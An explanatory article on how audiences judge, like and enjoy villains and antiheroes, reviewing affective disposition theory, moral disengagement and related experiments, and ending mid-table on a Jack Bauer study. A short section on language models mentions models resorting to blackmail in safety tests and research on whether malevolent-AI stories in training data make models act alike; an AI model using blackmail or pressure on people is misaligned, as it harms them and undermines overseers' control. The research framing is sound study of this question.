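# How audiences respond to villains and morally ambiguous characters, and whether language models respond alike

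## What kinds of characters are these, and how can an audience respond to them?

A villain is a character whose conduct the story and most of its audience treat as seriously wrong. A morally ambiguous character shows a pattern of both moral and immoral conduct. Both are popular in film, television, novels and games, and some have fan clubs and merchandise. Since the 1970s, media psychologists have studied how people's judgments of characters affect their enjoyment of stories. They have found that people enjoy stories about characters they condemn, sometimes share those characters' hopes and fears, and often behave afterwards as they did before. But people do sometimes copy the characters. In 2025 and 2026, AI researchers tested whether language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, come to act like malevolent AIs after being trained on accounts of them.

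Some of the disagreement about how audiences respond to villains is about what words mean. "People like Darth Vader" might mean that they approve of him, that they would want him as a friend, or that they enjoy watching him. Only the last is plausible for most viewers. We need to define the terms before we can use the evidence to settle the disagreement.

### Role and morals

"Protagonist" and "antagonist" are positions in a plot. The protagonist is the main character, and the antagonist opposes the protagonist's goals, whatever his or her morals. In Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables*, the former convict Jean Valjean, the protagonist, lives under a false name and raises an orphaned girl, while Inspector Javert hunts him for years. Valjean cannot stay free if Javert succeeds, which makes Javert the antagonist but does not make him a villain. Javert is honest and holds himself to the same law as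 everyone else, even asking for his own dismissal when he believes he has wrongly denounced a superior. His disregard for mercy is a grave fault, but his commitment to justice is sincere. Valjean is the one breaking the law. *Moral Intuition Prominence in Narratives Shapes Audience Attention and Affective Dispositions* (Baldwin, 2022) uses Valjean's choice between obeying the law and caring for the child as an example of moral conflict within a single character.

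A villain can also help the protagonist. Hannibal Lecter in *The Silence of the Lambs* is a villain because he murders and eats people, but he helps the protagonist, the FBI trainee Clarice Starling, at several turning points. *Do Dark Personalities Prefer Dark Characters?* (Kjeldgaard-Christiansen, Fiskaali and colleagues, 2020) describes him as a kind of helper.

An antihero is a protagonist who repeatedly does wrong but whom the audience is still meant to follow. The standard example is Walter White of the television series *Breaking Bad*, a chemistry teacher who starts making methamphetamine after a cancer diagnosis. One of his main antagonists is his brother-in-law Hank, a drug enforcement agent doing his job.

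A story usually spends more time with its protagonist and explains the protagonist's reasons more fully. If a reading experiment compares responses to a heroic protagonist with responses to a villainous antagonist, the characters differ in both role and morals, so the result cannot show which caused the difference in responses.

Tamborini and colleagues (2018), in *Using Attribution Theory To Explain The Affective Dispositions Of Tireless Moral Monitors*, sorted characters on a five-step scale based only on how far they violate common moral domains. Media researchers often take these domains from moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that lists five: care for those who suffer, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity.

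| Step | Conduct | A familiar character |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect hero | Never violates the moral domains | Superman, in his traditional form |
| Imperfect hero | Mostly upholds them | Jean Valjean |
| Morally equivocal character | Upholds and violates them to a similar degree | Severus Snape in *Harry Potter* |
| Imperfect villain | Mostly violates them | Hannibal Lecter |
| Perfect villain | Always violates them | Emperor Palpatine in *Star Wars* |

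Of these placements, only Lecter's comes from the typology itself. The others are open to argument and can change over the course of a story. Walter White starts *Breaking Bad* near the imperfect heroes, but by the last season it is hard not to class him as an imperfect villain.

Perfect heroes may be rare in practice. Eden, Oliver and colleagues (2015), in *Perceptions of Moral Violations and Personality Traits Among Heroes and Villains*, had participants choose heroes and villains from film and television and rate them on the five domains. The heroes broke norms of authority and purity, while the villains broke norms of care and loyalty. Saving and protecting people, which belong to the care domain, drove participants' impressions of heroes. Audiences can therefore still see a police detective who ignores orders and swears at the mayor as a hero, but they won't see a character who commits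 just as many offences, all of them cruel, that way. The five steps are useful for sorting characters, but audiences can respond very differently to two characters on the same step.

### Six responses

Moral judgment is a verdict on what a character does or on what kind of person the character is. The two can differ, since a viewer can condemn a theft and still think the thief is a decent man. Researchers usually collect ratings of approval or disapproval. Baldwin separately measured approval of the protagonist's behaviour, liking for the protagonist and liking for the story. According to affective disposition theory, the most influential account of how audiences enjoy drama, moral judgment causes liking, so researchers must measure the two separately to test that claim.

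*Stories in Action*, a review of research on narrative, defines liking as a positive evaluation of a character. Researchers call the full range, from strong dislike to strong liking, a disposition. Some studies measure it with a single question, which is a problem for villains. Kjeldgaard-Christiansen and colleagues observe that viewers may like a character because an actor plays the part superbly, as Heath Ledger did the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, without any of the warmth they would feel towards a friend. A high score on a single question could reflect either kind of liking.

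Cohen and Tal-Or, in *Antecedents of identification*, define identification as taking on a character's emotions and perspective and adopting his or her goals. It is temporary, and it involves more than understanding the character. A viewing questionnaire from UCLA (2024) has separate items for the two. One concerns understanding why the characters felt as they did, and another reads "I could feel the emotions the characters felt". For villains, Kjeldgaard-Christiansen and colleagues adapted questions from an established identification scale and added others. One of their items, which begins "I tend to want the villain to succeed", concerns sharing the villain's goals.

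Audiences can identify more strongly with a character without judging the character's actions more favourably. *Does believing something to be fiction allow a form of moral licencing* reports an experiment in which participants watched a video about a detective and a murderer, some believing it was fiction and others believing it was real. Those who thought it was fiction identified more strongly with the murderer, but they approved of the crime no more than the others did, and approval was low in both groups. The difference in identification was only just statistically significant, so the evidence is modest.

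Enjoyment is pleasure in the story as a whole, so a character can add to it without being likeable. Researchers usually measure it with a simple statement, such as the UCLA item "I enjoyed the episode". In an experiment with 313 participants, *When Good Characters Do Bad Things* found that bad characters were the least liked but were just as absorbing and suspenseful as good or ambiguous ones.

Appreciation is the sense that a story was meaningful, moving or thought-provoking, and people can feel it with or without much enjoyment. Schlütz (2022), in *The Paradox of Disgust Revisited*, surveyed 876 German fans of *Hannibal*, a television series in which Lecter arranges his victims as works of art. The fans rated their experience on seven-point scales, and a statistical analysis of which answers went together separated enjoyment, appreciation, suspense and a sense of artistic value. These were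 devoted viewers, and about a quarter of them had last watched the series a year or more earlier, so the survey is better evidence of how fans remember *Hannibal* than of how a casual viewer feels during an episode. Meier found a similar division in an online survey of 429 people about four series with morally ambiguous protagonists. People who liked the character more tended to enjoy the series more, and those who compared themselves more with the character on moral principles tended to appreciate it more.

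Adoption is a change in the audience member's own conduct towards that of the character. It is the only one of the six responses that takes place outside the story, and the hardest to measure. Asking people whether a film changed them shows what they believe about themselves, which may not match how they behave. A better test gives participants an opportunity to do what the character did, such as cheating in a game or sharing a reward, and compares them with people who saw something else. Some researchers settle for self-descriptions, or for opinions about crime and punishment. These are useful but don't establish adoption, because a person can come to understand criminals better, or want lighter sentences for them, and still obey the law.

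### One viewer of *Breaking Bad*

Near the end of the second season, Walter stands by a bed and watches a young woman, Jane, choke to death, because she has threatened to expose him and he is better off without her. A viewer might immediately judge that he should have turned her on her side and that letting her die was monstrous.

The viewer likes Walter less than she did an hour ago, but she still likes him because he is clever and awkward, and she remembers the man from the first episode. She identifies with him almost as much as before. Some episodes later, Hank has Walter trapped inside the camper van that holds his drug laboratory, and the knock on the door frightens her. She wants Hank to go away, even though he is in the right.

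The viewer's enjoyment and appreciation diverge towards the end of the series, when Hank is dead and Walter's family is falling apart. She finds the episode almost unbearable and would not say she enjoyed it, but she thinks it is the best thing she has seen on television. She spends the next day wondering how much of what people do "for the family" they really do out of pride.

That same day, a shop assistant hands her too much change and she gives it back, as she always has, so on this evidence there has been no adoption.

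Another viewer might respond quite differently. He might excuse Walter because the rival drug dealers are worse. Kjeldgaard-Christiansen and colleagues give this comparison as an example of moral disengagement, which means reinterpreting wrong conduct so that one's usual standards do not condemn it. Or the viewer might side with Hank from the start, dislike Walter throughout, and still enjoy every episode. The six responses can still be related, and Meier's survey found that liking and enjoyment were positively correlated. But measuring one response does not measure the others, and high identification with a drug dealer is no evidence that a viewer will deal drugs.

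### Adoption, distancing or neither

After a story, a person's conduct may move towards what the character does (adoption), move away from it (distancing), or stay the same. Someone who drinks less after a film about a drunk is distancing. The baseline for all three outcomes is how the person would have behaved without the story. Resembling the character afterwards is not enough to show adoption, because a habitual liar who lies after watching a film about a con man might have lied anyway.

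Dishonest people may also be more likely to choose films about villains. In a survey of 1,805 North Americans, Kjeldgaard-Christiansen and colleagues found that people who scored higher on narcissism, manipulativeness and callousness reported more positive engagement with fictional villains. If such people also behave worse, fondness for villains will correlate with bad conduct even if villains influence nobody.

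Researchers commonly estimate a baseline either by measuring the same people before and after the story or by comparing them with a control group that got a different story or none. The two methods can give different answers. *Why Do We Like Morally Ambiguous Characters?* (Grall, 2015) reports an earlier experiment in which Bowman and colleagues measured how much people liked Spider-Man before and after reading a story about him. In some versions he helped a child, and in others he killed a defeated and unarmed criminal. Among readers who also got his familiar origin story, liking fell by an average of 1.48 points when he killed the criminal and 0.5 when he helped the child. The second drop may have occurred because some readers started near the top of the scale, where their ratings had little room to rise. Comparing the two versions puts the effect of the killing at about one point, whereas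 a before-and-after comparison alone would have put it at about one and a half.

An average can also hide opposite effects that cancel out. Suppose that 40 of 100 people cheat at a puzzle after watching a neutral film, and 40 of another 100 cheat after watching a film about a charming swindler. The swindler film may have had no effect, or it may have led ten people to cheat who otherwise wouldn't have and stopped ten who otherwise would have. Because each participant saw only one film, we can't tell from the totals which happened.

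Measuring each person twice helps, but people's behaviour varies from day to day, so some will seem to have changed in each direction anyway. Evidence of a real effect would be more change than in the control group, or opposite changes in groups that the researchers had named in advance. Researchers could plausibly use the personality traits in the villain survey to define such groups, although that survey measured engagement with villains, not conduct.

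### Language models

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, one word or fragment of a word at a time. Developers train it in stages. The first and longest is pretraining, on very large amounts of text, much of it from the internet and books. Midtraining is a shorter stage that continues the same exercise on selected documents. Post-training then teaches the text predictor to act as an assistant in the ways its developers intend, and the resulting character that a chat model presents to users is called the Assistant. Fine-tuning is any further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Researchers now ask how models respond to villains because the training text contains many stories in which the villain is an AI, from HAL 9000, the ship's computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, to Skynet in the *Terminator* films. The Assistant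 is also an AI, so these stories are about its own kind, and Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, has pointed to such text in explaining why its models resorted to blackmail in safety tests. It is unclear whether enjoyment or liking has any counterpart in a model, but researchers can compare conduct directly. A baseline is also easier to obtain than with people, because researchers can train two copies of one model, leave the stories about malevolent AI out of one copy's training, and put both through the same tests.

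## Does moral judgment decide whom audiences like and what they enjoy?

According to affective disposition theory, audiences like or dislike a character largely based on whether they approve of the character's conduct. The theory holds that they then enjoy a story when things go well for characters they like and badly for those they dislike.

Suter and Döveling (2024), in *Seeing others suffer and enjoying it?*, trace the theory to cartoon studies that the communication researchers Dolf Zillmann and Joanne Cantor ran in the early 1970s. Each cartoon made a fool of one member of an unequal pair, such as a teacher and a student or an employer and an employee. People found the joke funny when the victim ranked above them, but not when the victim's standing was like their own. Zillmann and Cantor concluded that enjoyment of such a joke depends on how the audience feels about its target. Moral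 judgment had no real part in this first version of the theory, since a student can enjoy a teacher's humiliation without thinking the teacher immoral.

In 1976 Zillmann and Cantor extended the idea to drama. They argued that a viewer's disposition toward a character determines whether the viewer shares the character's emotion or feels the opposite. Researchers at the time generally assumed that viewers share characters' feelings, but if they always did, audiences would be downcast whenever the police caught a murderer. Psychologists call the opposite reaction counter-empathy. One form of it is schadenfreude, or pleasure at someone else's misfortune.

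### From conduct to enjoyment

For a 1975 experiment with children, Zillmann and Jennings Bryant wrote a story simple enough to show each step. Lewis (2012) summarizes the plot in *Understanding Developmental Differences in the Appeal of Narratives*. Two princes are supposed to share a kingdom. The bad prince has his brother thrown into a dungeon in the northern swamps so that he can rule alone. The good prince escapes, returns to the castle and decides what to do with his brother.

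The audience watches the princes and judges that the bad one did wrong by betraying a brother who never harmed him. From such judgments it forms dispositions, warm towards the good prince and hostile towards the bad one. These dispositions lead to hopes and fears. A child who likes the good prince hopes he will get out and dreads that he will spend his life on stale bread and water, while a child who hates the bad prince hopes someone will stop him. The more the ending fits these hopes, the more the child enjoys it.

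In 2000 Zillmann added a further judgment. According to *Eliciting guilt in virtual reality games*, the audience first hopes for or dreads an outcome, then considers whether it is just, and only then feels with the character or against him. So to enjoy a villain's suffering, the audience must also think he deserves it. Suter and Döveling connect this with the psychologist Norman Feather's account, in which people deserve a bad outcome when they have done something bad and were responsible for doing it. By this account, a student who cheats on an exam and fails it deserves to fail.

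Eden and colleagues note that the founding papers never explicitly define morality, and that in practice behaviour counts as moral if the viewer finds it appropriate. Viewers can't be judging this by counting violent acts. Eden and colleagues cite a 1958 study by Himmelweit and colleagues, in which adolescents recognised the heroes of westerns by their politeness, helpfulness and skill with a gun, and the villains by their drinking, gambling and bank robbery. Aggression did not distinguish heroes from villains, perhaps because the heroes were violent too.

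Two viewers with different morals can therefore form opposite dispositions towards the same character. The encyclopedia entry *Affective Disposition Theories* explains that the theory predicts what a person will enjoy, given the characters they like, but does not try to predict whether they will like a particular character.

### A worked example

To illustrate with made-up numbers, we can score a viewer's disposition towards a character from −3 (hatred) to +3 (devotion), and what happens to the character from −3 (ruin) to +3 (triumph). The product of the two scores, between −9 and +9, is what that character contributes to the viewer's enjoyment of the ending.

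| Ending | Disposition | Outcome | Contribution to enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The liked good prince wins back his kingdom | +3 | +3 | +9 |
| The hated bad prince loses everything | −3 | −3 | +9 |
| The hated bad prince keeps the throne | −3 | +3 | −9 |

The bad prince's downfall adds as much to the viewer's enjoyment as the good prince's victory, even though the viewer hates the bad prince throughout. A viewer can therefore loathe a villain and love the film without secretly admiring the villain. If the viewer disliked the bad prince only mildly, with a disposition of −1, the same downfall would contribute only +3. On this arithmetic, a writer can improve an ending by making the villain more hateful, as long as the villain loses.

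In the multiplication, a villain affects enjoyment only through what happens to him, which leaves out, for example, the pleasure of listening to Hannibal Lecter talk. The multiplication also implies that audiences always enjoy a story more when the villain is punished more, and Zillmann and Bryant's experiment was partly a test of that.

### How much punishment do children want?

Zillmann and Bryant gave their story three endings, and each child saw one. In the compassionate ending, the good prince forgives his brother and shares the kingdom with him after all. In the equitable ending, the prince banishes his brother to the swamps and threatens him with the dungeon if he returns. In the harsh ending, the prince has his brother bound and driven out of the kingdom for good, on pain of death.

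Four-year-olds enjoyed the harsh ending most, while children of seven and eight thought it too severe and preferred the equitable one. Zillmann and Bryant explained the difference with Jean Piaget's view that young children judge how bad an offence was by how severely it is punished. Piaget wrote of punishment, "The sterner it is, the juster". Older children can judge for themselves how serious the offence was and compare the punishment with it.

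The older children also disliked the bad prince less after the harsh punishment and more after his brother forgave him. Zillmann and Bryant attributed the first change to pity and the second to resentment. This suggests how the theory could account for too much punishment, since the audience has to keep disliking a villain to enjoy his ruin. Suppose a moderate punishment scores −2 and leaves a child's disposition toward the prince at −3, for a product of 6. The harsh punishment scores −3, but if pity raises the child's disposition to −1, the product is only 3.

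The original study had only ten children in each condition, however, and Lewis did not get the same result when he tried to repeat it with 305 children aged four to ten. The original materials no longer existed, so he rebuilt the story from the published description and correspondence with Bryant. Children under seven and those seven or older both enjoyed the compassionate ending most. On a five-point scale, the younger children rated it about two-thirds of a point above each of the other endings. The older children rated it 0.66 points above the equitable ending and 0.93 above the harsh one. Liking for the bad prince also did not follow the earlier pattern of pity and resentment.

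Lewis added a tale to the story, which the princes' mother tells them while they are growing up and which teaches either forgiveness or fair punishment. Every group heard one of these lessons, so we can't tell how the children would have responded to the story without one. But the lesson in forgiveness can't fully explain their preference, because the children who heard that a good king punishes fairly also preferred the ending in which he doesn't punish at all.

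Overall, the children in Lewis's study considered the punishments too severe, and they found the compassionate ending more appropriate than the harsh one. They didn't share the 1975 researchers' view of which ending was "equitable". Lewis's results count against the claimed difference between age groups and against the idea that children want to see wrongdoers suffer in proportion to what they did. The results are still compatible with the more general claim that children enjoy the outcome they consider just.

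Matthew Grizzard and colleagues found that people enjoy revenge more than forgiveness in stories, according to Neuroscience News' *Revenge is more enjoyable than forgiveness; at least in stories*. One of the researchers added that people can appreciate an ending even if it "doesn't seem particularly enjoyable".

### Testing the whole chain

The princes' story fixes who is good and who is bad, and varies only the ending. A fuller test also has to consider how the audience judges the characters, as *Soap opera exposure and enjoyment* (Weber, Tamborini and colleagues, 2008) did with a daytime soap opera over ten successive weeks. According to OnFiction's *Enjoying characters who behave well* (2011), each woman in the study watched one week's episodes on DVD, then rated how moral each character was, how well things had turned out for each, and how much she had enjoyed the show. The researchers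 also collected the Nielsen ratings, the television industry's estimates of how many people watch. Enjoyment and viewing figures were both highest when good things happened to characters who behaved well and bad things to characters who behaved badly.

The viewing figures are valuable because they don't depend on what people tell a researcher. But they cover only ten weeks, and the writing may also have been better in other ways in the weeks when justice was done.

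An experiment can deal with that problem by changing the conduct and the outcome while keeping the rest of the story the same. Researchers did this with a three-act story in a preregistered study published in the *Journal of Communication* in 2023. They put their hypotheses and methods on record before collecting the data. The main character behaves morally or immorally in the first act, behaves morally or immorally in the third, and meets a good or bad end, which makes eight versions.

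The main links of the theory held. Moral behaviour led readers to like the character, and readers who liked the character hoped for a good outcome. Disposition and outcome also interacted, meaning that the effect of a happy ending depended on how readers felt about the character, as in the multiplication in the worked example. This interaction predicted the readers' emotions, how much they liked the ending, and their enjoyment and appreciation of the story.

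The theory was better at explaining how much readers liked the ending than how much they enjoyed or appreciated the whole story. This makes sense, because a reader can be pleased with how things turn out and still find the story dull. It also means that much of what people enjoy in a long story must come from things the theory doesn't cover.

The experiment also found that readers wanted the characters they liked, the ones who had behaved morally, to do something immoral when it would improve their chances of a good outcome. Suppose a nurse spends the first act caring for strangers, and in the third she can keep her job only by lying to an inspector. Readers who like her for her kindness will tend to hope that she lies. A theory built on moral judgment can still explain this. Her early conduct has given her a high disposition score, so readers want her to have a good outcome, and the lie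 is a way to get it. Moral judgment can therefore lead readers to like a character and then, because they like her, to want her to act immorally. Raney (2004), in *Expanding disposition theory*, had already proposed that viewers defend their strong feelings about characters for the sake of enjoyment.

### What readers' faces show

Apart from the viewing figures, all of this evidence comes from asking people how they feel, and people may hesitate to admit to enjoying someone's misfortune. 't Hart, Struiksma and colleagues (2018), in *Emotion in Stories*, instead measured readers' reactions with electrodes over the muscle that produces a frown. Sixty students in the Netherlands each read 64 very short stories. In one, a man called Mark, driving in heavy rain, either slows down to spare a pedestrian or speeds up through a puddle to soak him. Later Mark is low on petrol and either finds a petrol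 station or ends up stranded.

Readers began to frown more within a second of reading that Mark had soaked the pedestrian, so they judged him quickly. The theory predicts that they would then frown when a considerate Mark was stranded and relax when an inconsiderate Mark was stranded. Only the first prediction held. For moral characters, frowning, measured against a baseline taken before each story, was about 21 percentage points higher after bad events than after good ones. For immoral characters, the difference was about one point and was not statistically significant, so the readers' response to bad luck disappeared but did not reverse.

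't Hart and colleagues suggest that two processes affected the same muscle in opposite ways. Readers partly re-create Mark's frustration in order to understand it, which makes them frown, while their sense that it serves him right relaxes the frown. Mark's offence may also have been too small. Soaking a pedestrian might lower readers' disposition toward him only to −1, and running out of petrol is a minor misfortune, so the theory would predict only faint pleasure, which the re-created frustration could easily hide. Murderers and tyrants might produce a clearer reversal.

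Brain scans also offer some support. In *Neural and Facial Correlates of Affective Disposition during Morally-Salient Narratives*, Mangus partially replicated an earlier finding that viewers' brain activity is most alike when they watch immoral characters being punished. Similar brain activity does not necessarily mean that the viewers felt pleasure.

### Does judgment come before liking?

Moral conduct makes people like a character, but liking may also have other sources and may in turn affect moral judgment. In "The Gordian Knot of Disposition Theory" (2020), Grizzard and colleagues tried to vary a character's morality and likeability independently. If the two were separate, it should be possible to create an upright character whom readers dislike and a wicked one whom they like. But morality and liking remained related even when the experiment varied them independently, according to *The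 boundary conditions of the liking bias in moral character judgments* by Bocian, Myslinska Szarek and colleagues (2022).

The result supports the theory in one way, by confirming that morality and liking are closely linked. But we would see the same link if judgment caused liking, if liking caused judgment, or if each caused the other, so the experiment doesn't establish that judgment comes first.

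Bocian and colleagues then tested the reverse direction, using supposedly real strangers instead of fictional characters. In their first experiment, 653 people in Poland believed they were on a video call with a woman who was trying to guess which emotions they were expressing. She was actually a recorded actress, who copied each expression for some participants and kept her face still for the others. The participants then read an assessment of her by her supervisor at work and rated her on seven-point scales.

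Participants whose expressions she had copied liked her more than the others did (4.92 versus 3.66) and thought her more moral. Among participants whose version of the assessment had no moral content, those she had copied rated her character 5.04 and the others rated it 3.98, although she had done nothing to show whether she was honest. Here liking came first and the moral judgment followed. Bocian and colleagues concede that copying someone's expressions might itself seem cooperative, and so slightly moral.

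Other participants read that she had altered her job sheet to hide being late. They thought much worse of her, but copying raised their judgment of her by as many points as it did when her honesty was unknown (3.59 with copying, 2.53 without). Liking had therefore improved their judgment of her without excusing the dishonesty. Among participants who read that she always admitted to being late, copying added less, about 0.6 points. Copying also affected how well people liked her at least as much as honesty did. It raised liking by 1.26 points, while the honest and dishonest versions differed by 1.10.

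The third experiment varied the order in which 398 people in Britain learned two things about an employee: that the employee shared most or few of their everyday preferences, and that the employee had falsified the job sheet. When the preferences came first, people judged a similar employee to be more moral than a dissimilar one (4.95 versus 4.37). After they read about the job sheet, their judgments fell by about two points on average, and the difference between the groups disappeared. When the job sheet came first, learning about the preferences raised judgments by only 0.68 points. Judgments rose whether or not the preferences were similar, so liking probably wasn't the cause. People were also less certain of moral judgments based on shared tastes than of those based on conduct, which may be why they changed their judgments so readily after reading about the job sheet.

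Audiences can start to like fictional characters, too, before the characters have done anything to judge. In *Expanding disposition theory*, Raney suggested that viewers sometimes recognise a hero or villain from other stories and take sides at once. Suter and Döveling add group loyalty and envy as reasons for hostility. Football fans enjoy a rival team's defeat without thinking its players have done anything wrong, much as participants in the cartoon experiments enjoyed seeing a superior look foolish.

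The claim that judgment always comes first is therefore too strong. Still, learning what someone has done usually changes people's moral judgment of them far more than a pleasant manner or a shared taste does, and it can override a favourable first impression. But Bocian and colleagues' participants knew the employee only from a form and a list of preferences. A viewer who has followed a character for five seasons knows much more, and one more dishonest act might not count for as much.

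## Why do audiences enjoy antiheroes?

In *Breaking Bad*, Walter White lies to his wife, poisons a child and has ten men murdered in prison, yet many viewers still hope he gets away with it. Affective disposition theory seems to rule this out, since viewers who disapprove of Walter should want him caught. If a viewer's disposition toward Walter has fallen to −2 and he escapes with his money, a +3 outcome for him, his escape should contribute −2 × 3 = −6 to her enjoyment.

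In one group of explanations, viewers find excuses for the antihero and so don't really disapprove. In another, they like the antihero because they follow the story from that character's point of view, whether or not they approve. Or audiences may like antiheroes less than the puzzle assumes. Krakowiak and Oliver's *When Good Characters Do Bad Things* reports an experiment in which people liked morally ambiguous characters less than good ones, but found their stories just as suspenseful and enjoyable. Wrongdoing made the characters less likable, as the theory predicts, but suspense seems to have made up for it. That may explain the appeal of a character whose good and bad deeds roughly balance. It is harder to explain why viewers stay on Walter's side once his bad deeds far outweigh the good.

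### Liking the protagonist first

Arthur Raney proposed in *Expanding disposition theory* that viewers can like a character before they have judged anything he does. People who have watched many crime dramas have a schema, a stored outline of how such stories usually go and who plays which part. When a new series fits the outline, they assume the lead character is the hero and like him at once. They then have a reason to keep liking him, because a story is less fun when its main character is repulsive. If he does something wrong, they look for a way to see it as acceptable. Janicke and Raney (2015) write in *Exploring the Role of Identification and Moral Disengagement* that viewers judge protagonists to be moral because they are protagonists.

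*Dexter*, a television series about a police blood analyst who kills murderers, fits this proposal well. Granelli and Zenor (2016), in *Decoding "The Code"*, attribute its popularity to its use of classic police-show devices in a story about a killer. Viewers who know those shows expect to side with whoever is hunting the culprit, which in this series is usually Dexter.

*Character Gender and Disposition Formation in Narratives* reports an experiment that tested both halves of Raney's proposal. The researchers showed 270 students a picture of a character who looked like a hero, with light clothes and a relaxed face, or like a villain, with black clothes, a stern face and a scar. Before reading any story, the students rated the heroic-looking character 4.48 for morality on a seven-point scale and the villainous-looking one 3.20. They then read a story in which a runaway trolley was about to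 kill five workers, and the character either diverted it onto a track where it killed one person or did nothing and let the five die. The students approved more of diverting the trolley (4.99) than of doing nothing (3.85).

Neither the character's looks nor the students' first impression of his or her morality significantly affected how far they approved of the conduct. If people excuse characters they already favour, the students should have been more lenient toward the heroic-looking one. Grizzard and colleagues had found such a bias in 2018 with the same trolley story, but did not find it in their 2020 study. There is good evidence that people form moral impressions from schemas, but these experiments provide little evidence that the impressions lead them to excuse a character's conduct. However, the students had no attachment to the stranger in the picture, and someone who has watched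 Walter White for three seasons has much more reason to want to excuse him.

Readers in Bowman and colleagues' Spider-Man experiment already liked the character, but they still held a killing against him. According to Grall, Bowman and colleagues expected a darker past to soften the effect, because readers would find a more complicated Spider-Man harder to judge. Some readers therefore got a new origin story, in which he tries to rob a bank and then loses control of his powers and kills his uncle. Their liking fell by 1.9 points when he later killed the criminal and by 1.03 when he helped the child instead. Both drops were about half a point larger than after the familiar origin, so readers seem to have counted each misdeed separately.

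Grall suggests that readers were working out why Spider-Man acted as he did. According to attribution theory, which describes how people explain behaviour, observers tend to attribute a single act to circumstances and a repeated one to the person. This would also explain some of viewers' patience with an antihero, even if they are still judging him. When Walter first makes methamphetamine, a viewer can blame his cancer. By the fifth season he has turned down several ways out, which makes it much harder to blame his circumstances.

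*Exploring How We Enjoy Antihero Narratives* (Shafer and Raney, 2012) reports three studies that further support Raney's proposal. Shafer and Raney found that moral judgment may matter less to the enjoyment of antihero stories than affective disposition theory predicts, and that cues for moral disengagement affect enjoyment. They also found that seeing one antihero story changes how people respond to similar ones, which suggests that viewers can learn a schema specific to antihero stories. Someone who has watched *The Sopranos*, about a mafia boss, may start *Breaking Bad* expecting the lead, Walter White, to do terrible things and expecting to follow him anyway. Such a viewer knows that Walter isn't a hero and may not feel any need to excuse him.

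*Explaining the role of character development* builds on Shafer and Raney's work, using an experiment and a content analysis of two morally ambiguous narratives. It concludes that the way a character develops is central to how viewers respond, so expectations formed at the start can't be the whole explanation either.

### Eight excuses for a drug maker

The psychologist Albert Bandura introduced the idea of moral disengagement to explain how people come to accept conduct that their own standards forbid. In his account, people keep to their standards largely to preserve their self-respect, so to do harm, or to defend someone who does, they need to see the harm in a way that leaves their self-respect intact. Bandura listed eight ways of doing this, and *The Role of Moral Disengagement* (Krakowiak and Tsay, 2011) illustrates them with excuses for torture. A viewer could use all eight to excuse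 Walter White for making and selling methamphetamine.

| Mechanism | What the viewer does | The excuse for Walter |
|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | Finds a worthy purpose | He is dying and wants to provide for his family |
| Euphemistic labelling | Gives the act a milder name | He is only "cooking" |
| Advantageous comparison | Sets it beside something worse | Tuco, who buys the drug from him, beats one of his own men to death |
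| Displacement of responsibility | Puts the decision on someone in authority | His employer, Gus Fring, gives the orders |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Spreads the blame over a group | Many other people move and sell the drug |
| Distortion of consequences | Ignores or plays down the harm | His product is very pure, so it can't be that dangerous |
| Dehumanisation | Regards the victims as less than human | The people who smoke it are just junkies |
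| Attribution of blame | Holds the victims responsible | Nobody forces them to buy it |

Clingman (2020), in *Sympathizing With Antiheroes*, points out that stories usually give viewers cues for these excuses in the dialogue or in a character's past. In *Breaking Bad*, Walter is diagnosed with cancer in the first episode, before he has made any drugs, and the show seldom dwells on the people who use what he makes.

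Krakowiak and Tsay tested whether such excuses affect enjoyment by having 312 students read a short story about Craig, who is climbing Mount Everest. Craig helps a stranded climber, but he has also embezzled money, and he and a companion leave a third man behind. The students rated how much they agreed with excuses for him, such as that embezzling from a company doesn't really hurt anyone.

Students who excused Craig more also liked him more, with a standardized coefficient of 0.40, so a student one standard deviation above average in excusing him was, on average, 0.4 standard deviations above average in liking him. Liking him predicted how pleasant and entertaining students found the story (0.35) and, less strongly, how much they thought about it or wanted to discuss it (0.17). The students had also answered questions about everyday wrongdoing, such as whether small lies are acceptable,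 and those who gave more lenient answers made more excuses for Craig (0.49).

The averages support the theory less well. On scales from 1 to 7, the students' agreement with the excuses averaged 2.34, well below the midpoint, while their liking for Craig averaged 4.11, just above it. Moral disengagement may help explain why some students liked Craig more than others did, but most seem to have tolerated him without it.

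Krakowiak and Tsay also told half the students that the story was true and the other half that it was fiction. They expected students to excuse Craig more when he was fictional, because nobody had really been hurt, but they found no significant difference. The label only partly convinced the students, though. Those told the story was true rated its truth at 4.56 out of 7 on average, and the others at 2.56.

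In 2013, Krakowiak and Tsay-Vogel tested how motives and outcomes affect people's opinions of a character. Boston University's *Allure of the Antihero* describes the experiment. People aged 19 to 30 read different versions of a story in which the protagonist does something that seems wrong, either for selfish reasons or to help someone else. They viewed the character more favourably when the motive was altruistic, and also when things turned out well, even if the motive was selfish.

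Moral disengagement isn't needed to explain the effect of motive. Stealing medicine for a sick child is less bad than stealing it to sell, and affective disposition theory already assumes that audiences judge motives as well as acts. The effect of the outcome is better evidence that readers were excusing the character, because a happy ending doesn't change what the character chose to do. But people also judge by outcomes outside fiction. They are usually harder on a drunk driver who hits someone than on one who happens to get home safely, so the readers may have been applying their ordinary standards.

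### Seeing the story through the antihero's eyes

Raney and Sophie Janicke came to favour a different explanation, which replaces the approval in the original theory with identification. A viewer who takes on Walter's goals and fears temporarily shares his problem, so she can want him to escape without thinking he deserves to. They cite an earlier experiment by Raney and colleagues, in which viewers liked a protagonist more in a clip framed as an antihero story than in one framed as a hero story. Identification with the antihero predicted how much viewers enjoyed the clip, but moral judgment of his behaviour did not.

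In a 2015 study, Janicke and Raney showed 101 people a 42-minute summary of the first season of *24*, a series in which the agent Jack Bauer breaks the law to stop attacks on the United States. The summary included several of Bauer's questionable acts and ended with him shooting the main villain, who he wrongly believed had killed his daughter. The 40 fans of the series enjoyed the summary more than the 61 nonfans did, averaging 8.00 against 5.85 on an 11-point scale. They also identified more with Bauer, averaging 3.21 against 2.78 on a five-point scale.

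Janicke and Raney then used regression to estimate how strongly each of seven ratings predicted enjoyment when the other six stayed the same. These are the standardized coefficients for four of them.

| Rating | Fans | Nonfans |
|---|---|---|
| Finding Bauer attractive as a person (sociable, funny) | −0.42 | 0.29 |
| Identifying with Bauer | 0.21 (not significant) | 0.34 |
| Approving of Bauer's behaviour | −0.39 | −0.21 (not significant) |
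| Sympathy for Bauer | 0.61 | 0.05 (not significant) |

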